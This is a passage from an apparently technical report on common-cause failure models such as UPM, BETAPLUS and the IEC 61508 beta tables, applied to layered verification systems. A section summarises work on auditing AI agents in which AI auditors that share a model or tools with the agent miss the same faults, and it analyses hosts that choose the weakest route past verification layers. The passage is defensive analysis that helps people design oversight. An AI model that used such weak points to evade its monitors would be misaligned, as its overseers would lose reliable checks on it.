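Raising the redundancy and diversity grade by one step halves β, while perfect grades for understanding, analysis, operator interaction, safety culture and both environmental subfactors together reduce it by only 8%. An engineer who wants a lower β therefore has a strong reason to work on the worst grade first, which is reasonable if the scores are right. The result is also very sensitive to one judgement, since two analysts who agree on seven grades but differ over whether the eighth is an A or a B can get values of β that differ by a factor of two.

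A single A also prevents a low β. With an A for environmental tests and an E for everything else, β is 0.024; if the A is for operator interaction instead, β is 0.060. Good grades elsewhere cannot cancel a bad one, whereas in the method that multiplies values for 19 defences, one good value could lower the whole result.

A given grade adds the same number of points whatever the other grades are, and Zitrou argues that this conflicts with how defences behave in practice. The method also produces a single number without an error range, even though both the grades and the scores come from judgement.

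Unlike the ordinary beta-factor model, UPM gives credit for extra channels, because Brand and Gabbott made redundancy part of a subfactor. But one grade covers both the number of channels and how much they differ. Rowlands and El-Shanawany criticise the method for not distinguishing all the possible voting arrangements. Any two failures disable Zitrou's two-out-of-three system, yet it gets an A, the same grade that a simple one-out-of-two system would get.

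### The cut-off for a whole system

The method is "unified" because the analyst can use the same eight grades to estimate either β or the probability that the entire system fails when needed. The second estimate, called a *cut-off*, runs from 10⁻⁶ for the best grades to 10⁻² for the worst. The analyst follows the same steps as for β, but with different weights and a different divisor.

Brand and Gabbott took the idea from a method that Bourne and colleagues published in 1981, which assigned a limiting failure probability to each basic type of system design. Redundancy, diversity and fail-safe design counted in a system's favour, while complexity, difficulty of testing and the need for human action counted against it. The method did not separate dependent from independent failures, because Bourne and colleagues assumed that dependent failures would dominate.

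A cut-off has the advantage of requiring even less information than β. To use β = 0.051, an engineer also needs the failure probability of one channel. If that is 0.001, shared causes disable the system with probability 0.000051, and if it is 0.01, with probability 0.00051. The cut-off is the same in both cases because it uses no data about the particular system.

That is also its weakness. Zitrou reports that Ansell and Phillips argued in 1994 that the cut-off was meant as an indication and that engineers should not treat it as an estimate of reliability. Their objection seems right, because two systems with identical grades can contain very different equipment. A number that ignores the difference can indicate roughly how vulnerable a type of design is, but not how often a particular system will fail.

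The cut-off's limits would mislead designers of verification regimes, who might want to use it because they know neither β nor how often each layer misses a violation. The worst grades on all eight subfactors still give a failure probability of only 1%, and there is no reason to think that a badly designed set of layers would miss only one violation in a hundred. The best grades give a probability of one in a million, the same as for six fully independent layers that each miss one violation in ten.

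### Use in British reactors

Engineers had good reason to use UPM for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors. International databases of common-cause failures cover the parts these reactors share with water-cooled ones, but many of their components are unique. Britain operates few of these reactors and common-cause failures are rare, so the reactors' own records contain little data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany describe UPM as the normal approach for this fleet, and Zitrou called it the most widely used method in the British nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues found that it was little known in other sectors.

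By 2014 the operator, EDF Energy, was looking for a replacement for UPM. It commissioned a study of *alpha factors*, the fractions of failure events that involve one component, two components, three and so on. Analysts calculate them from operating records. In preliminary results based only on the gas-cooled reactors' records, the fractions for three or more components were all zero, probably more because there were few events than because the reactors were immune to larger failures. Rowlands and El-Shanawany then looked at ways to combine the British records with more general estimates from the United States. An operator that leaves UPM because it lacks data therefore still has to bring in evidence or assumptions from elsewhere.

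Critics object that the weights came from discussions with engineers and the analysis of electrical systems, so they have little direct connection to operating experience with pumps or valves. They also object that UPM makes no allowance for changes in common-cause failures over time, and that it treats a pump that runs continuously like one on standby, although a fault in a standby pump can stay hidden until the next test. Comparisons with reactor data have since led some analysts to recommend changing the weights.

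### BETAPLUS

The consultancy Technis developed BETAPLUS to try to fix some of these problems. Technis's proprietor, David J. Smith, wrote a doctoral thesis on reliability prediction and common-cause failure and helped with the first draft of IEC 61508, according to his author biography for *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*. BETAPLUS adds scores as UPM does, but replaces the broad grades with specific questions. It has separate checklists for equipment with and without programmable electronics.

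Zitrou lists the main additions. One is a category for diagnostic tests, covering how often they run and what share of faults they detect. BETAPLUS also separates the defences that benefit from more frequent testing from those that do not, much as IEC does with its X and Y columns. The score sheet for programmable equipment, in O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, has columns A and B, which have nothing to do with UPM's grades:

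| Question | Maximum in column A | Maximum in column B |
|---|---|---|
| All signal cables separated at all positions | 15 | 52 |
| Channels on separate circuit boards | 85 | 55 |
| or in separate racks | 90 | 60 |
| or in separate rooms or buildings | 95 | 65 |
| One electronic channel and one mechanical or pneumatic | 100 | 25 |
| or one electronic channel and one relay channel | 90 | 25 |
| or one computer and one hardwired electronic channel | 70 | 25 |

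The analyst can give any share of these points from 0 to 100%, so a plant with most of its cables separated earns most of the points, whereas it would earn none under IEC. The alternatives are also mutually exclusive, so their points do not overlap as IEC's do. In the IEC draft, moving logic channels from separate boards to separate cabinets raises their points from 4 to 7. In BETAPLUS, the comparable move from separate boards to separate racks adds little, raising the maximum for both columns together from 140 to 150.

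Wilde Analysis, a distributor of the software, states that its developers calibrated BETAPLUS against 25 field results, and that users can calibrate it further with their own. This improves on weights set by discussion alone. But the seven questions above have 14 maximum scores, and they cover only part of two categories. Twenty-five results are enough to check whether the values of β are too high or too low overall, but too few to determine how many points each question should carry. The individual points in BETAPLUS must still depend largely on judgement, as Zitrou also concludes.

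### Differences from the IEC table

The eight groups in the IEC table correspond almost exactly to the eight subfactors of UPM, as one would expect from their common origin in Humphreys's work. The weights do not correspond. The next table compares each group's share of the 100 available points for logic in the IEC draft with the subfactor's share of β in a UPM system that has an A on everything:

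| IEC group / UPM subfactor | IEC | UPM |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10% | 16% |
| Diversity and redundancy | 20% | 12% |
| Complexity / understanding | 10% | 12% |
| Assessment / analysis | 10% | 12% |
| Procedures / operator interaction | 10% | 20% |
| Competence / safety culture | 10% | 10% |
| Environmental control | 10% | 12% |
| Environmental tests | 20% | 8% |

UPM gives environmental testing its smallest weight, although the item ties for the largest in the IEC table. UPM gives operator interaction its largest weight, twice the item's share in the IEC table. The shares are not strictly comparable, because an IEC point counts the same at any score, while a step in UPM counts for much more at the bad end of the scale. Still, the two groups started from the same list and disagreed by a factor of two or more about how much some items matter, and neither had the failure records to settle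 it.

UPM users make eight broad judgements, while IEC users answer dozens of fairly concrete questions. Two people would probably find it easier to give the same answers to IEC's questions. Unlike IEC's method, UPM gives no credit for diagnostic tests.

For undetected failures, the IEC draft allows only three values of β for each kind of equipment. Hauge and colleagues complain that an engineer usually has to improve several answers before β changes. In UPM, every change of grade alters β, though sometimes trivially. Hauge and colleagues also question whether Humphreys's upper limit of 30% is too high for modern equipment, but note that IEC's 10% may be too low for some facilities.

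Neither method gives much weight to whether the same staff work on every channel. IEC gives a few points for using different people, while UPM's operator interaction and safety culture subfactors, as Zitrou describes them, measure the quality of the procedures and training. Suppose one well-trained technician calibrates all three level transmitters on a vessel from a clear written procedure. Both UPM subfactors might get a D, together adding 0.001 to β. Sending three technicians would not obviously improve either grade, although the transmitters would no longer all depend on one person's work.

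Both methods give more attention to a shared environment. In UPM, separation, environmental control and environmental tests make up 35% of β when everything is rated A. The corresponding IEC groups have 40% of the points. These questions are useful for network taps and power meters in one data centre, since heat or a power fault could disable several devices. They would be little help in assessing two layers that compare their observations with the same false declaration.

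A shared signing key fits even less well. The nearest subfactor is probably redundancy and diversity. If two layers score an A on that subfactor because they share the key, and an E on the rest, β is only 0.036, but anyone who steals the key may be able to deceive both layers. Even an A on all eight subfactors gives a β of only 0.30.

Shorthill and colleagues faced the same problem with software. Redundant controllers often run identical programs, so one defect can disable all of them, and a limit of 0.30 is far too low. So they raised the upper limit of Humphreys's method to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and human interaction. They also replaced separation with *input similarity*, because two controllers in different buildings can still fail together if the same input triggers the same defect.

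The revised method also changes how the analyst groups components. For example, controllers A, B and C might follow the same maintenance procedures, while only A and B are in the same room. The analyst scores one β for the group of three and another for the pair, then adds them to find the total share of A's failures that come from common causes. The sum can exceed 1, which is impossible for a share, so the analyst must then scale the values down. This way of grouping would suit verification layers where some share a vendor and others share a key. However, the new software weights are still judgements, because there were no failure records for the software.

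## Formal analysis: what a sum of points can and cannot represent

Better failure records could correct the weights in UPM and the IEC table, but both methods also add up the points for each answer. Adding them relies on an assumption about how defences combine, which anyone can examine without failure data.

### Defences that change each other's value

Zitrou bases her objection to UPM's fixed scores on *multiattribute value theory*, the part of decision theory for ranking options that differ in several respects. A sum can represent a ranking only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*, meaning the trade-offs among any of them don't depend on the state of the rest.

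Zitrou's counterexample uses three subfactors: analysis, safety culture, and redundancy and diversity. One design has strong redundancy and a poor safety culture, and another has weak redundancy and a good safety culture. Suppose the two are equally well defended when nobody has analysed dependent failures in either. If engineers have instead analysed both thoroughly, they have presumably already considered redundancy and kept the arrangement that best withstands common causes, so extra redundancy should be worth less. Zitrou therefore expects the design with the good safety culture to be better defended.

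UPM cannot reproduce this change. With the recalculated scores, a D for redundancy and an A for safety culture add up to 25 + 1,500 = 1,525 points. An A for redundancy and a D for safety culture add up to 1,800 + 21 = 1,821. The redundant design scores 296 points lower, or 0.006 lower in β, whether analysis gets an A or an E.

Different weights would not help, because no fixed set of weights can make the order of two designs depend on a grade they share. Multiplying the scores would not help either, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The IEC lookup table only converts a total into β, so it has the same limitation. IEC's factor Z lets some defences interact with diagnostic tests, but only in β for detected failures.

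Zitrou gives two further examples. Analysis should help more with a complicated new system than with a simple standard one, and good procedures should matter more when staff understand the system poorly. These are weaker objections to a checklist because they concern the size of an effect, which multiplication could represent.

The redundancy example depends on her expectation about what an analysis achieves, and an analysis could just as well show that a design needs more redundancy. Verification layers are a clearer example. If two layers trust the same signing key, a host that has stolen the key can deceive both, even if different vendors made them. Separate vendors help only if the layers also have separate keys, but a sum gives credit for separate vendors either way.

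### The influence diagram

Zitrou's alternative is an *influence diagram*, a network of decisions and uncertain quantities with arrows showing which affect which. Zitrou, Bedford and Walls published it as an extension of UPM. They built it with help from experts for emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations.

The grades in the diagram do not add directly to β. Each defence acts on the rate rᵢ of failures from a particular root cause, on the probability Pᵢⱼ that such a failure spreads to all the generators through coupling factor j, or on both. The rate of common-cause failures is then

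λ_CCF = Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢPᵢⱼ

The six root causes include human error and faults inside the component. The three coupling factors are shared hardware, shared operation and a shared environment. The experts also judged which defences interact. For some pairs, the effect of each defence depends on the level of the other, while for others the effect changes only when a defence crosses a threshold.

Asking experts about every combination of eight grades would take 390,625 questions. Zitrou, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Bayes geometric scaling model for common cause failure rates*, describe the formula that avoids this. Each improvement in a defence multiplies a failure rate or a coupling probability by a fraction. The experts then need to estimate only the starting rates and probabilities, the fractions, and how the fractions change when defences interact.

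The next table shows how much the diagram's common-cause failure rate and UPM's β each fall when one defence goes from the worst grade to the best and everything else stays at the worst.

| Defence raised from worst to best | Cut in common-cause rate, diagram | Cut in β, UPM |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 78% | 12% |
| Analysis | 57% | 12% |
| Operator interaction | 46% | 20% |
| Environmental tests | 46% | 8% |
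| Safety culture | 43% | 10% |
| Diversity (with redundancy in UPM) | 31% | 12% |
| Environmental control | 25% | 12% |
| Separation | 23% | 16% |

The cuts in the UPM column add up to about 100%, as they must in a sum. Those from the diagram add up to 349%, so they cannot all be additive. The columns differ partly because they measure different things. Better understanding prevents many failures that would have affected only one generator, so it can greatly reduce the common-cause rate without changing β much.

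The diagram fixes the problem with addition but requires more expert judgement. Zitrou describes her thesis as a test of feasibility and did not intend its numbers as a definitive model. The diagram also assumes that each failure has one root cause and spreads through one coupling factor. But Pᵢⱼ can take any value up to 1, so the structure does not limit β to 0.30.

### The ceiling on a single item

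If the worst possible answers give a β of B, and one item contributes a share w of the points behind B, then a bad answer on that item adds at most wB to β. In Zitrou's three-component example, the worst grade for redundancy adds 1,750 / 50,000 = 0.035. Operator interaction, which has the largest weight in UPM, adds 3,000 / 51,000 = 0.059. In the IEC table, no combination of bad answers raises β above 5% for logic or 10% for sensors and actuators.

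Suppose two layers trust one signing key, the host obtains the key with probability 0.10, and a stolen key is the only way to get false data past either layer. Every miss then has the same cause, so β is 1 and both layers miss together with probability 0.10. An analyst who used β = 0.035 would calculate 0.013, about an eighth of the true value.

Larger weights would not solve this. For one bad answer to give β = 1, its score has to equal the divisor d. If a shared key and a false declaration each scored d, a system with both would get β = 2, but β is a fraction of failures and cannot exceed 1. The designer would have to cap β at 1, and the method would no longer be a plain sum.

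Engineers can argue that the low ceiling is harmless because a shared key never belonged in the checklist. This holds only if the analyst notices the shared key, and neither checklist includes a question about keys. The argument follows existing advice from Hauge and colleagues and the IAEA to model such dependencies separately. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) likewise reserves parametric models, such as the beta factor, for multiple failures with no clear root cause that an analyst can model explicitly.

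### A formula for shared parts

A model that does treat shared parts explicitly comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They study audits of AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision. When the auditor is also an AI system, it may use the same underlying model or software tools as the agent and miss the same faults. For one class of fault they write:

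γ = 1 − Π(1 − γ_c)

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

β = γ / p

Here γ_c is the probability that shared part c makes both reviewers miss the fault, and Π denotes the product over all shared parts. γ is the probability that at least one shared part has this effect. If none does, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability q. Each reviewer's total probability of missing the fault is p, and β is the fraction of p that comes from shared parts. Both reviewers miss the fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)q².

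The formulas also apply to two verification layers. Suppose the layers share a signing key (γ_c = 0.02), a vendor (γ_c = 0.03) and the host's declaration (γ_c = 0.05), and suppose q = 0.05. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Shared parts | γ | p | β | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Key and vendor | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.51 | 0.052 |
| Key, vendor and declaration | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.68 | 0.099 |
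| The same, but the key always defeats both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the shared declaration nearly halves the probability that both layers miss, but β falls only from 0.68 to 0.51 because p also falls. Anyone comparing designs therefore needs both the joint miss probability and β.

Adding the values of γ_c for the three parts gives 0.10, close to the correct 0.097. Adding is a good approximation when each shared part seldom causes a miss, which is roughly what engineers expect of well-designed channels in a plant. It is inaccurate when one part is decisive, as in the last row, where replacing the vendor and the declaration would achieve nothing until somebody dealt with the key.

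### The floor under extra reviewers

If k reviewers all share the same parts, they all miss a fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. As k grows, the last term quickly approaches zero and the probability approaches γ. With the three shared parts above, no number of reviewers brings the joint miss probability below 0.097. Adding one reviewer that shares nothing with the first can reduce this probability more than adding any number that share parts with it. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two fully independent reviewers both miss 1%, which is lower than any number of reviewers with shared parts can achieve when γ is above 0.01.

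This floor is less certain than it looks, because reviewers with no part in common can still miss the same difficult faults. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, raised a problem that Ghanem and Al-Bander now acknowledge. They had calculated γ from a result on panels of AI judges, which implied a β of about 0.46. But a model without any floor, in which some faults are simply harder to find than others, fits the same results for one reviewer and for a pair:

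| Number of reviewers | All miss, shared-part model | All miss, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Tests on pairs of layers therefore cannot establish how much a third layer would add. That would require testing at least three layers together, and even a test of three might not distinguish a small floor from none. The floor calculated from pairs is the highest value consistent with the pairs.

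Ghanem and Al-Bander also concede that nobody can yet estimate the individual γ_c. Their formula assumes that shared parts cause misses independently of one another, so it overstates γ when two parts fail through the same mechanism.

### Weakest-link grades and undisclosed parts

Alongside the formulas, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. *Principal* independence depends on who appoints, pays and controls the auditor. *Substrate* independence depends on which technical parts the auditor and agent share. *Evidence* independence depends on who could have falsified the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor that runs the agent's own model on the agent's reports scores 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0.

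The argument for taking the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander used assumed probabilities to calculate worst-case detection for all 64 combinations of grades. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average of the three grades overstated the protection in 92% of combinations, and the lowest grade overstated it in 27%.

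Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade still loses a lot of information. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, worst-case detection ranges from 0 to 51.6%. An internal team with separate technology and well-protected records gets grades of 1, 3 and 3 and reaches 51.6%, while an audit with three 2s has a higher overall grade but reaches only 45.8%. A 2 on one scale may also be worth more than a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades, which is sensible, although the percentages follow from their assumptions and are not measurements.

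Their rule for missing information is more useful here. If either side withholds the origin of its components, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". In their calculations, grade 1 means β = 0.70, compared with 0.46 for grade 2 and 0.05 for grade 3. In the IEC table, by contrast, an engineer who cannot confirm that two channels had different designers loses only a few points.

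The rule gives vendors a reason to disclose, but it relies on truthful disclosure. Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask for the running configuration, since a package can load fewer rules than its name and version suggest. A host with military or commercial secrets may refuse to disclose this, and its layers would then get a high β even if they were independent. Overestimating β is probably the right error for a verifier to accept, though it could make a useful layer look almost worthless.

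### Violations that the host chooses

A β for valves describes failures that occur without anyone intending them. Suppose a host has two violation routes, and the probability that both verification layers miss a violation is 0.02 on route A and 0.30 on route B. If violations were randomly distributed, with 90% on route A and 10% on route B, both layers would miss 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048 of them. A host that knows the probabilities will choose route B every time and succeed with probability 0.30, more than six times the average.

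To see what this does to β, suppose also that each layer alone misses with probability 0.10 on route A and 0.35 on route B. The shared-part formulas then give:

| Violations | One layer misses | Both miss | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A only | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Route B only | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Random mix, 90% A and 10% B | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.32 |

The layers are the same in every row, and only the host's behaviour differs. A β of 0.32 is correct for the random mix but badly wrong for a host that selects route B. Even if the layers were independent on each route, they would appear dependent in a random mix, because both would do worse on the difficult route.

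The probability of 0.30 applies when the host knows which route is weak and always takes it. If the host picks route B with probability w, both layers miss with probability 0.02 + 0.28w. The host may pick route B less often because it doesn't know which route is weak or because route B costs too much. But the verifier can seldom be sure that the host doesn't know, so the worst route is the safer basis for a decision. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise report the worst class of fault alongside the average. In their calculations, an internal audit that uses the agent's own model family and ordinary provider logs catches 3.0% of faults on average and none in the worst class.

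An analyst can still use a beta factor by scoring β separately for each route, just as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose estimating it for each class of fault. The verifier should then look for the route with the highest joint miss probability, which may not have the highest β. Both layers miss about 0.9% of violations on a route with β = 0.90 and p = 0.01, but about 11% on a route with β = 0.12 and p = 0.30.

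Scoring by route takes much more work. Six layers form 15 pairs, so ten routes would require 150 scores. The questions also have to change, because answers about cabinets and training would be the same for every route and give the same β. The analyst can score only the routes that somebody has thought of.

### Models that separate the causes

Nuclear analysts face a related problem when they know why a component failed, because an average over all causes is then of little use for predicting whether an identical component will fail too. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) compares two models that treat each cause separately.

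The *partial alpha-factor model* estimates, for each coupling factor, what share of failures could spread through it and what fraction of those do. For example, if half of all failures could spread through shared maintenance and 10% of those do, while the other half could spread through a shared design and 4% of those do, the average is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07. If the analyst learns that maintenance caused a failure, the weight on maintenance becomes 1 and the result is 0.10. The calculation is still a sum, but a single cause can bring the result to 1 if every failure could spread through it and every one does.

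The *general dependency model* in O'Connor and Mosleh's *A General Cause Based Methodology* uses three probabilities for each cause: that the harmful condition exists, that it also reaches a second component (*coupling strength*), and that a component exposed to it fails (*fragility*). Once the condition exists at one component, the probability that it reaches a second and causes a failure there is the coupling strength multiplied by the second component's fragility.

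The components can be of different kinds. O'Connor and Mosleh's example has two diesel generators and three pumps, some of which share maintenance staff, installation procedures or a room. If all failures were independent, the system would fail with probability 0.000048. With the shared causes included, the probability is 0.00022, and after one pump has failed it is 0.038. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real plant.

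A stolen signing key fits this model well. If two layers share a key, their coupling strength is 1. A layer that accepts anything with a valid signature has a fragility of 1, while a power meter that uses no key has a fragility of 0.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless prefer the partial alpha-factor model for American reactors, mainly because it is easier to build into the existing software and plant models. The failure database would first need a new classification system, and it has only 434 common-cause events to spread over 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. Only 25 of those events involve diesel generators. The partial alpha-factor model also requires identical components. Verification layers differ from one another and have no failure database, so the general dependency model seems the better choice for them, but all its probabilities would have to come from judgement or new tests.

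### Ranges instead of single values

UPM and the IEC table turn judgements into one value of β with no range around it. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, show how much a single value can conceal. They start from a standard formula that combines an expert's opinion with observations:

estimate = (n + st) / (N + s)

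Here N is the number of failures observed, n is the number of those that were of the kind in question, t is the share the expert expected, and s is the weight given to the expert's opinion, measured in observations.

In their example, a group of four components has had 36 failures, and none disabled all four. An expert who expected 0.5% of failures to disable all four, with s = 10, estimates 0.1%. An analyst who starts by treating one, two, three and four failed components as equally likely, with s = 4, estimates 2.5% from the same data, more than twenty times the expert's figure.

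Their remedy is *robust Bayesian* analysis, which replaces the single starting opinion with a set of them and reports the lowest and highest results. With t between 0 and 0.5% and s between 1 and 10, the estimate for all four components lies between 0 and 0.11%. This range depends on which starting opinions the analyst includes, and the 2.5% falls outside it.

It also leaves out some of the effect of chance. In another of their examples, two power lines fail together three times in 12 years, or 0.25 times a year, and the method puts the expected rate between 0.19 and 0.24. The observed rate lies above this range because the analyst had expected fewer double failures. *A Robust Data Driven Approach to Quantifying Common-Cause Failure in Power Networks* (Troffaes and Blake, 2013) extends the approach to components that differ, which would be necessary for applying it to verification layers.

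With no observations, N is zero and the range is exactly what the experts supplied. A verifier can still use the formula to calculate how far testing would narrow the range. For example, a verifier might initially allow any value from 0 to 1, with s = 10, for the fraction of one layer's misses that a second layer repeats. This fraction is at least β. After ten misses with no repeat, the upper limit is 10 / 20 = 0.50, and after 90 it is 0.10. If the first layer misses one violation in ten, collecting 90 misses requires about 900 staged violations on a single route.

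The shared-part formulas also work with ranges. Suppose γ_c lies between 0.005 and 0.10 for a shared key, between 0.01 and 0.10 for a vendor, and between 0.01 and 0.50 for a declaration. Then γ lies between 0.025 and 0.595, which is too wide a range to justify confidence in the pair. But the ranges for the parts indicate where testing would help most. Lowering the upper limit for the declaration to 0.10 reduces the upper limit for γ to 0.27, while halving the upper limit for the key reduces it only to 0.57.

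## Field records: how scored values compare with counted failures

Counting failures at plants where the equipment has run for years can show whether a checklist gives roughly the right β, which can't be judged from the soundness of the checklist's structure alone.

Hauge and colleagues counted common-cause failures at six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They started from about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the short reports that staff file when they find something wrong with equipment. At each installation, they spent three to five days going through the notifications one by one with the plant's automation, mechanical and process engineers. The group classified each one as a safe failure, a dangerous failure that a self-test had caught, or a dangerous undetected failure. Only the dangerous undetected failures counted towards β. The seven main groups of equipment had 795 of them,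 and 211 of these belonged to 55 common-cause events.

### What counted as a common-cause event

Failures counted as an event if components of the same type failed from the same root cause and staff discovered the failures in the same test or at the same time during operation. The components did not have to back each other up, so two valves that failed together on neighbouring sections of a plant counted as an event. This rule probably makes β too high for redundant pairs.

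The time limit, by contrast, lowers the counted β. Five level transmitters failed when cold weather iced up their tubing, but they failed on different occasions, so they did not count as a common-cause event. Hauge and colleagues called such cases potential common-cause failures, left them out of β, and later used them as evidence about causes.

### Two estimators with opposite biases

The level transmitters had 54 dangerous undetected failures. Of these, 41 occurred singly and 13 in three events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The first estimator is the share of failures that belong to common-cause events:

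β₁ = 13 / 54 = 0.24

The second treats every event as if it had disabled exactly two transmitters:

β₂ = (2 × 3) / (41 + 2 × 3) = 0.13

For redundant pairs, the first estimator tends to be too high because it assumes that a common-cause event that disables one transmitter always disables its partner, although some nearby transmitters may survive. The second tends to be too low because it counts the nine-failure event as only two failures.

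Hauge and colleagues preferred a third estimator, which allows for the number of transmitters exposed to the same cause. If each group has n transmitters and event j disables Y_j of them, then

β₃ = Σ Y_j(Y_j − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ Y_j]

This is the fraction of a failed transmitter's neighbours that failed with it, averaged over all the failed transmitters. With n = 9 transmitters in each group, it is 76 / 432 = 0.18. But the records did not show which transmitters formed a group, so Hauge and colleagues set n to the number that failed in the largest event. If the groups had contained 18 transmitters, the same failures would give 0.08.

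The next table gives the counts, the first two estimates and the β that Hauge and colleagues finally suggested. The last column has the values from a 2013 handbook, which came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data.

| Equipment | Undetected failures | In common-cause events | Events | β₁ | β₂ | Suggested β | 2013 β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12 | 24% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
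| Blowdown valves, which release pressure | 73 | 17 | 4 | 23% | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers, which close air ducts | 44 | 23 | 6 | 52% | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11 | 22% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 16% | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 8 | 29% | 26% | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 9 | 29% | 18% | 15% | 6% |

Every suggested value is more than twice the handbook value and above 10%, the highest β that the IEC table can give for sensors and actuators. The second estimator tends to be low but still gives at least 10% for every group, although it also includes components that never backed each other up.

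The suggested values still contain judgement. For fire dampers the third estimator gave 37%, and Hauge and colleagues cut this to 20% because it seemed too high for a general value. The study is good evidence that the maximum on the IEC scale is too low for this equipment, but it gives no IEC scores for the six installations, so readers cannot tell from it which questions carry the wrong points. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, have since revised the values of β with a much larger set of records, so engineers should not use the 2015 values as current inputs.

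### Differences between installations

For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one installation, every undetected fire damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while other installations had no common-cause events for some types of equipment. The same event rarely occurred at more than one installation.

Chance must explain some of this spread, because twelve shutdown valve events over six installations is an average of only two each. A single event can also make up much of the count. In one, badly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly, more than a quarter of all the shutdown valves in common-cause events. But local conditions clearly matter too, so an average β of 12% may be badly wrong for any particular plant.

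### Deciding whether failures had the same cause

Counting failures takes judgement, as scoring defences does, because somebody has to decide which failures belong together. In seven of the eleven pressure safety valve events, the only evidence that the failures were related was that valves near each other had failed in the same test. The notifications gave no cause. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed together, apparently because their shafts needed lubrication, and the same six failed again two years later. Nobody had investigated further, and the reviewers counted these as two events.

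The way a valve is tested can create a false failure record. At some installations, staff tested pressure safety valves by listening for them to open, and recorded a failure if noise made it hard to tell whether a valve had opened. Two working valves in the same noisy area could therefore be recorded as a common-cause failure.

The choice of which failures to exclude matters just as much. One installation had 34 undetected failures of an old type of flame detector and replaced every detector of that type. Hauge and colleagues excluded these failures but acknowledged that they could have counted them as one common-cause event. Including them would raise the first estimate for fire detectors from 29% to 54%, but the second only from 26% to 28%.

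Plant staff had not registered many of the multiple failures as common-cause failures, even when several tests had revealed the same fault, so a β calculated from the maintenance system's codes would have been much too low.

### A measured value adjusted by a checklist

Since β varied so much between sites, Hauge and colleagues wrote checklists for adjusting the measured averages. The engineer starts with the average β for a type of equipment and multiplies it by a factor for the particular plant. Each question has a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The engineer then rates the plant's defence:

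- 3.0 if there is no defence
- 1.0 if the defence is about average for the industry
- 0.5 if it is better than average but has a limited or undocumented effect
- 0.1 if the plant has documented a strong effect

The factor is the sum of each weight multiplied by its rating. An irrelevant question drops out, and a question that nobody can answer yet gets 1.0. The worked example for shutdown valves has 20 questions, including these:

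| Question | Weight | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have design reviews considered the required closing time? | 15% | 1.0 | 0.150 |
| Has analysis shown that the actuator is strong enough in all foreseeable conditions? | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Do staff review the test frequency in light of past failures? | 3% | 3.0 | 0.090 |
| After finding a failure, do staff check other valves for it? | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
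| The other 16 questions | 73% | various | 0.525 |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.790 |

The adjusted β is 12% × 0.79 = 9.5%. It could range from 1.2%, with the best rating on every question, to 36%, with the worst. This covers all but the top of the observed range of 5% to 40%.

The questions are also based on the failures that occurred. Closing time has the largest weight because slow closing accounted for 153 of the 266 undetected failures of ordinary shutdown valves. However, the weights are still partly subjective, and the study does not test whether installations with worse ratings had a higher β. It also has no checklist for process transmitters, which include the miscalibrated level transmitters.

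The factor is still a sum, so each question can add only a limited amount to β. The closing-time question can add at most 0.15 × 3.0 × 12% = 5.4 percentage points.

### Reactor records and UPM

Comparisons with reactor data suggest that UPM errs in the other direction. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a 2010 benchmark by Dewailly, Bonnevialle and Nguyen, in which UPM gave significantly higher probabilities of common-cause failure than a calculation from plant data. They also cite a 1994 report in which Bickley, Brand and Peirce used records of emergency diesel generators and similar systems to check the importance of different defences, and concluded that three of UPM's weights might need adjusting. Brand had apparently also helped to develop UPM.

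Scored values have therefore been too low in one industry and too high in another. These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different checklists and equipment. But a simple correction, such as doubling every score, would not fix both, and it is hard to say whether checklists in general underestimate or overestimate dependence.

The alpha factors that EDF Energy considered as a replacement come from operating records, but they also depend on judgement. Analysts rate each event for how close together the failures occurred, how badly each component had deteriorated and how likely a shared cause was. The shared-cause rating is 1.0 if the analyst believes the cause was the same. It is 0.5 if the report does not directly say so but there is evidence of the same root cause, and 0.1 if the report points to different causes but there is still some evidence of a common one.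 An event rated 0.5 counts five times as much as the same event rated 0.1.

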